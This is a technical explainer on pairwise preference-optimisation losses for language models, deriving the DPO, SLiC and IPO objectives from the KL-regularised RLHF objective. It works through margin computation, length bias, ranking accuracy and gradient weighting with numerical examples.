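# Pairwise preference-optimisation losses for language models: hinge and logistic objectives on policy-versus-reference log-ratios

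## Preference pairs, policies and reference models

Pairwise preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged to be better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, and this change is measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known version, applies a logistic loss to the measured change. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) applies a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays flat.

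Developers use such losses in post-training, a late phase of making a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define with rules. Lambert says most of the recent innovation has been in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

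### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

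T is the number of tokens and π is the language model. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses.

Suppose someone asks how to start making tea, and the response consists of the tokens "Boil", "water" and an end-of-response marker. The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, whose product is 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

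Real responses have far smaller probabilities. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰, so software works with the log-probability instead, which is about −139. Differences between log-probabilities are easier to interpret than the values themselves. A difference of 1 means that one response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

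Scoring an existing response is much faster than generating a new one. The model can compute every term of the sum in a single pass because all the tokens are already available. Generating a response takes one pass per token, since each token depends on those before it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A model that has only been pretrained has learned to continue text, not to answer prompts. Lambert gives the example of prompting Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

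Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on them. The loss for one example is −log π(y|x), the negative of the sum above, usually averaged over tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this loss reinforces every token equally. The model can learn about quality only from the choice of examples.

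Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that most datasets pair each input with a single target text, so the model gets no direct supervision for ranking two plausible responses, and its probabilities often rank them badly. As a result, output can get worse when a search procedure considers more candidates and picks a more probable one. More SFT helps only a little. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) continued fine-tuning a summarisation model on only the preferred summaries from a comparison dataset. Its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a ranking model, rose only from 45% to 52%.

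The policy π_θ, where θ denotes the weights that training changes, usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. The reference model π_ref is usually a second copy that stays frozen, so the two are identical at the first step of training.

A developer may have a public set of comparisons but not the SFT model that wrote the responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) handle this case by fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the text in the pairs, though it cannot recover the original SFT model.

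### How people and model judges produce the pairs

In the standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt x, the chosen response y_w (for "win") and the rejected response y_l (for "lose"). Labellers compare responses because writing an expert answer takes more work and scores for single responses are less reliable. The triple does not record how strongly the labeller preferred y_w.

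The responses in a preference pair need not come from the policy being trained. The Reddit TL;DR dataset, a common benchmark for summarising forum posts, contains human choices between summaries from several different models. Reusing such data saves the expense of new labelling, but the policy then learns from responses it might rarely write itself.

A second model can also label which response is preferred. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human comparisons. It takes a prompt and two candidates marked A and B, and outputs one of the two letters. The probability of "A" is used as the estimated probability that a person would prefer the first candidate. They randomised the order of the candidates to remove any position bias. On held-out pairs, the ranking model agreed with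 the human label 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogue. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise in the human labels. Even so, a policy trained on such labels will see many pairs ranked the opposite way from how a given person would rank them.

Developers can replace the human comparisons with judgements from a general language model that follows a written rubric. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues note that their method works with either kind of feedback. The same is true of any loss that takes only the triple as input, although the policy will learn the preferences of whichever judge produced the labels.

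### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these yes-or-no choices to a numerical score. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that the probability of a preference depends on the gap between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred. The chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 99.3% for a gap of 5, and it stays below 100% for any finite gap.

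The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. Comparisons can therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The model also restricts which combinations of preferences people can have. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No assignment of rewards fits circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to reward maximisation itself, which presupposes that the responses have a single order from worst to best. Where they do not, it is better to model the preference between two responses directly, because separate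 rewards can only approximate it.

### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Before pairwise preference-optimisation losses, the usual way to train on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after SFT. In the first, developers fit a reward model r_φ, typically the SFT model with an added layer that outputs one number. They choose its weights φ to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences under Bradley-Terry, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the dataset.

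In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. A penalty holds it near the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Tang and colleagues define as an average over the policy's own samples:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y sampled from π_θ

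The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the policy always produces the first response, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The log-ratio is averaged over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing, however far its probability has fallen.

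With the penalty in place, the second stage maximises this objective over θ:

E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

D is the set of prompts, E stands for an average, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Suppose the first response in the two-response example has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. With β = 1, the 80/20 policy scores 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61, while the policy that always gives the better response scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. With β = 0.1, the order reverses, as the 80/20 policy scores 0.78 and the other policy scores 0.93.

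Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that produces very different text may get high scores for poor answers. Without a penalty, the policy can also collapse to a single high-scoring response.

Sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable, so developers cannot maximise the objective by differentiating through the generated text. They have mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. PPO normally needs an additional network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished response how good the finished one will be.

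### What a pairwise loss replaces

A pairwise loss merges the two stages into one round of supervised training on a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues derive such a loss by showing that the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective determines the reward gap between any two responses, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be applied directly to the policy. During training, the policy scores two existing responses instead of generating new ones, and no separate reward model is needed.

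The clearest saving is in memory. PPO-based RLHF, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps four models loaded at once: policy, reference, reward and value. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues put this at 4p, where p is the number of weights in the policy, against p for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF needs only p because it uses an extra SFT term, rather than a reference model, to keep the policy near its starting point. DPO does use a reference model, so it needs 2p with both models loaded, though it trains only the policy.

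Pairwise training also saves time. In the PPO system that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used for comparison, each batch of 512 responses had to wait for the update from the previous batch, and training used about a million responses in all. A step of pairwise training takes about as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Some of this advantage depends on which versions of the methods are compared. One variant of SLiC-HF still trains a ranking model and generates about 800,000 responses, nearly as many as the PPO run, but it saves time because a fixed model generates them all beforehand, in parallel. The memory gap has also narrowed since 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer reinforcement learning methods that don't use a value model, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

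It is unclear whether DPO's lack of a separate reward model reduces quality. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that RLHF relies on two approximations: that single rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model generalises from its training data to whatever the policy writes. DPO avoids the second. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, starts from the finding that iterative versions of DPO generally outperform training on a fixed dataset, and uses controlled experiments to identify the explicit preference model in the iterative procedure as a key factor. This suggests that a separate preference model can generalise well enough to be worth using, at least in the settings Zhang tested.

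### The order in which the methods appeared

The first of these methods was SLiC, which Zhao, Khalman and colleagues introduced in October 2022. It used a hinge loss on pairs ranked by similarity to a reference text, without using human preferences. In May 2023 SLiC-HF applied the loss to human feedback, and DPO appeared the same month. Liu, Zhao and colleagues introduced Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) in September 2023. Their paper also added the reference model to the hinge loss, making that loss a direct counterpart of DPO. Azar and colleagues submitted their paper on IPO, which uses a squared loss, on 18 October 2023. DPO was only starting to spread by then. Lambert dates its breakthrough to models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 late that year, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. In February 2024 Tang and colleagues grouped the logistic, hinge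 and squared losses into one family, Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO), whose members differ only in the convex function they apply to the same quantity.

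## How the margin is computed from four log-probabilities

The quantity these losses share is the log-ratio margin, ρ. It combines the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each give to the chosen and the rejected response:

ρ = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

Each bracket is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The margin is positive when the chosen response has a larger log-ratio than the rejected one, even if both are less likely under the policy.

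### Deriving the margin from the KL-regularised objective

For a single prompt, the objective in RLHF is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy π. Rafailov and colleagues find the best policy by defining a new distribution that combines the reward with the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

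Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is the one with no divergence from π*, which is π* itself.

In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, Z is 0.5 × e + 0.5 × 1, or about 1.86, and π* gives the responses probabilities of 73% and 27%. This policy scores 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 of the 80/20 policy.

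With real responses nobody can compute Z directly, because the sum covers every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ responses of just 20 tokens. However, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt:

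r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

The right-hand side is βρ for the policy π*. In the example, the two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and their difference is 1, the same as the reward gap. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and uses βρ as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the loss −log σ(βρ). The response's implicit reward is β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

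Rewards written this way can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z = 1. In the example, it assigns rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0.

The proof requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the same condition for the policy. Language models normally satisfy it, since their output layer gives every token a positive probability.

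### One template for the three losses

Tang and colleagues write the loss for a pair as f(βρ), where f is a function of one number, and average it over the dataset. The three main choices of f are:

| Loss | Method | f(βρ) | Value at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.69 |
| Hinge | SLiC, with a reference model | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1 |
| Squared | IPO | (βρ − 1)² | 1 |

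The logistic entry is another way of writing −log σ(βρ). All three functions slope downwards at zero, so training starts by raising the margin.

The template comes from binary classification. The two responses are the input, the label records which one was preferred, and the sign of βρ is the prediction. The most direct loss would count wrong predictions, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The functions in the table are smoother substitutes. Tang and colleagues list others from the classification literature that no preference method had used, such as the exponential loss exp(−βρ) from the AdaBoost algorithm.

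The meaning of β varies between papers. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) gives IPO in its original form, (ρ − 1/(2β))², which has the same minimum as the table's version if the table's β is twice as large. The same paper gives SLiC as max(0, β − ρ), with ρ computed from the policy alone. In that formula β is the target margin itself, whereas the table's hinge loss has a target margin of 1/β. Copying a value of β from one paper into another's formula can therefore set a very different target.

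### When the loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimum

The derivation of DPO used the Bradley-Terry model, but Tang and colleagues prove a more general equivalence that does not need it. Minimising the average of f(βρ) directly gives the same policy as first fitting a reward function by minimising the average of f(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), then maximising the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The proof uses the formula for π*, which matches every reward function to a policy. A matched reward and policy have the same loss on every pair, so a reward that minimises the first loss is matched to a policy that minimises the second.

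The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global minimum, but real networks and optimisers guarantee neither. It also assumes that a minimum exists, and the logistic loss has none when preferences are one-sided.

Even when these conditions hold, the fitted reward may describe people's preferences poorly. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry model implied that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, the preferences still have a clear order, but no rewards can reproduce them exactly under that model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger network cannot remove this error, although it can reduce the error from a network too small to represent the best available rewards.

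### How software computes the four numbers

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response " blue." and the rejected response " green.". TRL joins the prompt to each response, splits the results into tokens, and runs both sequences through the policy to get the log-probability of every token.

A mask then removes the terms for the prompt and padding. Summing the remaining terms gives log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x). Including the prompt would change the implicit reward of each response, which TRL logs separately, but not ρ, because the prompt tokens have the same log-probabilities in both sequences and cancel. By default, TRL also cuts sequences off after 1,024 tokens, so later tokens do not affect the margin.

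Running the same procedure with the reference model gives the other two log-probabilities. These stay constant during training, so TRL can compute them for the whole dataset in advance. The reference model then doesn't have to stay in memory, which removes most of the extra memory that DPO needs compared with SLiC-HF. Computing them in advance does not work with the TRL setting that periodically updates the reference model during training.

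Suppose the four log-probabilities for a pair are as follows:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −52 | −60 | 8 |
| Reference model | −55 | −58 | 3 |
| Log-ratio | +3 | −2 | ρ = 5 |

The chosen response is now about 20 times (e³) as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about a seventh as likely. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have therefore risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

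With β = 0.1, the default in TRL, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2 and the scaled margin is 0.5. The logistic loss is 0.47, the hinge loss 0.5 and the squared loss 0.25. At the first step of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference model, every pair has ρ = 0 and the losses equal the values in the earlier table. So a DPO run that does not start at a loss of about 0.69 probably has a bug or the wrong reference model.

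### The reference model as a threshold for each pair

The last column of the worked example gives a second way to calculate the margin, which Rafailov and colleagues use in their published code:

ρ = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The first bracket is the policy's log-probability gap, here 8. The second is the reference model's gap, here 3. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference gap as a constant for each example. The margin is positive only when the policy's gap exceeds this threshold.

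Training does not change the reference model, so the gradient of ρ is ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x). The reference model affects only the size of the update, because it helps determine ρ and therefore the slope of f at ρ.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities makes the loss depend on what training has changed. A response full of rare words has a low log-probability under both models, so the subtraction removes most of that effect. The original SLiC loss omits this subtraction and requires the same gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses in every pair.

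With β = 0.1, the hinge loss has a target margin of 10, so in the worked pair the policy's gap has to reach 13 before the loss is zero. If the reference model instead favoured the rejected response by 12, a gap of −2 would be enough, even though the policy would still give the rejected response the higher probability.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when the reference model favours the rejected response, DPO has to overcome those odds. The loss does not give such pairs any extra gradient weight. Both pairs in the hinge example start at ρ = 0 with the same loss and the same gradient weight, although one needs a much larger change before the policy prefers the chosen response.

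### Why a positive margin does not mean the chosen response is more likely

In another pair, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −70 and the rejected one −58. After training, the policy gives them −66 and −59. The log-ratios are +4 and −1, so ρ is 5, as in the worked pair, and each loss in the table has the same value as it does for that pair. However, the policy still makes the rejected response e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely as the chosen one.

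*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) separates two measures. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share for which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which means ρ > 0. TRL logs reward accuracy, so a rising accuracy curve in TRL doesn't show that the policy ranks more pairs correctly.

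Four open 7-billion-parameter models ranked held-out pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing. Tulu-2-DPO and Zephyr-DPO both reached 42%, while Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT reached 40%. This is probably partly because chosen responses are usually longer and so have lower total log-probabilities. When log-probabilities were averaged over tokens, the four models scored 53% or 54%.

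To see how much of this the objective itself explains, Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy for DPO or RLHF satisfies

log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α))

With α = 73% and β = 0.1, the last term is about 10. This is too small to reverse a reference gap of −12, so even the optimal policy would favour the rejected response. With β = 0.05, the term is about 20 and the ranking reverses.

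Such cases explain only a small part of the low scores. Without length normalisation, the four models' median ideal accuracy across a range of β values was between 93% and 99%. Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking. Most of the shortfall therefore came from training that stopped far from the optimum, or from failure to generalise to new pairs, rather than from the optimum itself.

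In more recent work, Wills and colleagues prove that a predictor with the lowest possible logistic loss also has the highest possible reward accuracy. If the average loss is 0.02 above the minimum, reward accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below its maximum. They give no such guarantee for ranking accuracy, and they note that both responses can become less probable while ρ is positive.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat policies that have a positive margin but favour the rejected response as a failure specific to DPO. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy prefers the chosen response in every pair. This condition seems too strong, because Z cancels whichever response π* favours, and their own formula for the RLHF optimum gives the same result as the equation above. They acknowledge that RLHF can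 also favour the rejected response, but regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They propose adding a constraint that the policy must prefer the chosen response, which changes the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

How much a low ranking accuracy matters depends on what the model is for. Chen and colleagues consider it more relevant than reward accuracy because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality, because it rose with the win rate while the policy was close to the reference model, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy had moved far away. If a policy is very unlikely to write either response in a pair, how it ranks them has little effect on its output.

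### How response length affects the margin

Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up in long responses. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A chosen response of 300 tokens then has a log-ratio of 6, and a rejected response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 2. The margin is 4, although the policy has not learned which response is better. If the shorter response were the chosen one, the margin would be −4. Both signs reverse if training has lowered the log-probability of every token instead.

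*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates that of short ones, which makes DPO-trained models wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), however, reports little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on responses from the preference data, although length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on responses generated by the trained policy.

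The definition of KL divergence suggests why the policy's own responses behave differently. When the policy samples a token, the average log-ratio of that token is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, which is never negative. The sum therefore tends to rise as the response gets longer, whether or not the response is good. *LaSeR* (2025) shows this for 32 solutions that the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote to one competition mathematics problem. The running log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in all 32, though one problem is a small sample.

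The effect matters most when developers use implicit rewards to label new pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO model ranked its own responses to create data for another round of training. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Subtracting a length penalty made the winners 21 characters shorter than the losers on average. Some of the original bias may have come from human labellers who preferred longer answers, so the sum over tokens need not account for all of it.

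Another remedy is to average the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does. The averages are much smaller than the sums, so β has to be larger to give a similar scaled margin. *Limite 1B* uses β = 5.

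## The logistic loss

DPO's loss for a single pair is

−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

The logistic loss approaches zero as ρ grows. When ρ is far below zero, the loss is close to −βρ, so it increases almost linearly as ρ decreases.

### Maximum likelihood and logistic regression

With βρ as the reward gap, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of σ(βρ) that a labeller picks the chosen response. Suppose three pairs have scaled margins βρ of 0.5, 1 and −1. The probabilities of the recorded labels are 62%, 73% and 27%, and the probability of all three is their product, about 12%. Maximising this product is the same as minimising the sum of the three losses, which are 0.47, 0.31 and 1.31. DPO is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation, where the aim is to find the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable.

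Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a number z with the formula σ(a + bz), and fits the intercept a and the slope b to the data. Liu and colleagues describe the DPO version as having a "fixed slope and zero bias". The developer sets the slope, β, before training, and training changes ρ by changing the policy's weights. An intercept would favour whichever response came first in the formula, even if the two were identical. Without one, swapping the responses changes the sign of ρ and correctly turns a prediction of 73% into 27%.

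If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, the average loss for that pair is

−α log σ(βρ) − (1 − α) log σ(−βρ)

The average loss is lowest when σ(βρ) = α, which means βρ = log(α/(1 − α)), the log-odds of the preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) calls this a standard result and notes that under Bradley-Terry the log-odds equal the true reward difference. For α = 73%, the best scaled margin is 1, which gives an average loss of 0.58. If labellers agreed at that rate on every pair, a held-out loss of 0.58 would be the best possible. But a training set usually has only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous and the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

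Liu and colleagues argue that DPO is not strictly maximum likelihood, because its pairs come from other policies instead of the optimal policy π*. This objection seems too strong, because a regression estimates the probability of a label given the pair, and Liu and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula does not depend on where the pairs come from. The source of the pairs does matter when data are scarce, or when the policy cannot fit every preference at once.

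### The gradient and its parts

The derivative of log(1 + exp(−z)) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Setting z = βρ and using the gradient of ρ from the previous section gives

∇loss = −βσ(−βρ) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent moves the policy's weights in the opposite direction, so each step has three parts:

- The gradient weight βσ(−βρ) sets the size of the step.
- The term ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) pushes up the probability of the chosen response.
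- The term −∇log π_θ(y_l|x) pushes down the probability of the rejected response.

The gradient term for the chosen response is the supervised fine-tuning gradient on that response, multiplied by the weight. The term for the rejected response has the same form but the opposite sign. If both responses begin with the same words, the two terms cancel on those words, and the update comes only from the words that follow. The term for the rejected response can also lower the chosen response's probability, even while ρ rises.

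The formula is correct in the main text of the original paper by Rafailov and colleagues, but the derivation in the appendix swaps the two responses inside σ. The swapped version would give the largest weights to pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

σ(−βρ) is also the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, so it measures the model's error on the pair. If many people label the same pair, a share α of the labels pushes ρ up and the rest push it down. The net push is β[α − σ(βρ)], the gap between the real preference rate and the predicted one, multiplied by β. It is zero when the prediction is right.

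### How the weight changes with the margin

With β = 0.1, the loss and the weight take these values:

| Margin ρ | Loss | σ(−βρ) | Gradient weight βσ(−βρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 5.01 | 0.993 | 0.099 |
| −10 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The weight σ(−βρ) starts at 1/2 for every pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that it falls continuously as the margin grows, because its derivative with respect to βρ, −σ(−βρ)σ(βρ), is always negative. Misordered pairs, those with ρ below zero, therefore get the largest weights. The weight never reaches zero, so no pair drops out of training.

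A pair's weight can at most double from its starting value, however badly the policy misorders the pair, but it falls to about one seventy-fifth of that value at a margin of 50. In practice, the weighting mainly reduces the influence of pairs the policy has already learned.

The weight σ that the logistic loss gives a pair does not depend on how much better the chosen response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with a logistic loss that has no reference model and multiplies log-probability gaps by 0.05. In one pair, the better solution has a reward 10 points higher, and the model gives the two solutions almost the same probability. In another, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the model favours the worse solution by 50 in log-probability. The predicted probabilities of the correct label are 50% and 8%,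 so σ is 0.50 for the pair with the large reward difference and 0.92 for the pair with the small one.

This problem is most serious when the labels are exact, as in combinatorial optimisation, where a program can compute which solution is better. But if human labels followed Bradley-Terry, two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 would each win about half the time, and the opposing labels would partly cancel. The net push on the trivial pair would be about 0.43β, slightly below the 0.50β for the important pair.

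### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the language model can degenerate without the weight. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood, which directly raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient on the lowering term. They tested it on writing positive film reviews but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses there were generally meaningless. In one sample summary of a Reddit post, the model wrote the word "when" over and over.

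The DPO paper attributes the unweighted loss's failure to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected response's probability. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit, so this loss has no minimum. The policy can always reduce it by making rejected responses even less likely, which also damages the other text it generates. In DPO, the gradient on a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows.

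The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that misordered pairs must get the most weight, because the reference model affects only the size of each update, so removing the weight also removes the reference model. It also doesn't show that the weight needs this particular shape. A hinge loss limits the same process more crudely, with a constant weight that drops to zero once the pair reaches its target margin.

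Later papers differ on how the weight should vary with the margin. *FocalPO* (2025) adds a factor to the DPO loss that makes the weight bell-shaped, so that pairs near ρ = 0 weigh most and pairs with large positive or negative margins weigh less. This is meant to reduce the influence of pairs on which the implicit rewards strongly contradict the label, some of which may be mislabelled, and to concentrate on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking gives this some support, since a large weight on wrongly ranked pairs may achieve little.

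*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO's weight is essential because it suppresses updates for preferences already learned and concentrates learning near the decision boundary, ρ = 0. The formula supports the first claim but not the second, because the weight keeps rising as ρ falls below zero and is largest for the pairs furthest on the wrong side of the boundary. FocalPO's bell-shaped weight fits the description better.

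### When preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry

The maximum-likelihood argument assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues examine what happens when this assumption fails, and distinguish three sources of error: preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce, a network too small to represent the best available rewards, and limited data.

Wills and colleagues first show that the logistic loss itself is not the cause of the problem. A predictor that could assign any value to any pair would learn the log-odds of each preference. Under the guarantee from the previous section, which links a low logistic loss to a high reward accuracy, the shortfall in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. The proof uses the fact that the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the real and predicted preference probabilities. When the divergence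 is small, the two probabilities are close, and a prediction can pick the wrong response only if they are on opposite sides of 50%. They present this as a standard result from classification theory applied to DPO.

DPO's predictor is more constrained because each prediction must be a difference between two scores. For any three responses A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero. Wills and colleagues test whether the real log-odds also sum to zero. They add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, square the sum, and average the squares over random triples. This average, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when some set of rewards reproduces the preferences.

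In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, Bradley-Terry requires an 88% preference for A over C. The log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are then 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. If the real preference for A over C is 73%, the log-odds are 1, 1 and −1, and the sum is 1. If preferences are circular, with C preferred to A at the same 73% rate, all three log-odds are 1, so the sum is 3 and its square is 9.

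For a large enough network, the lowest achievable loss exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most about one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this excess, proportional to the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove it. The lower bound applies only if neither the real preferences nor the predictions come too close to 0% or 100%.

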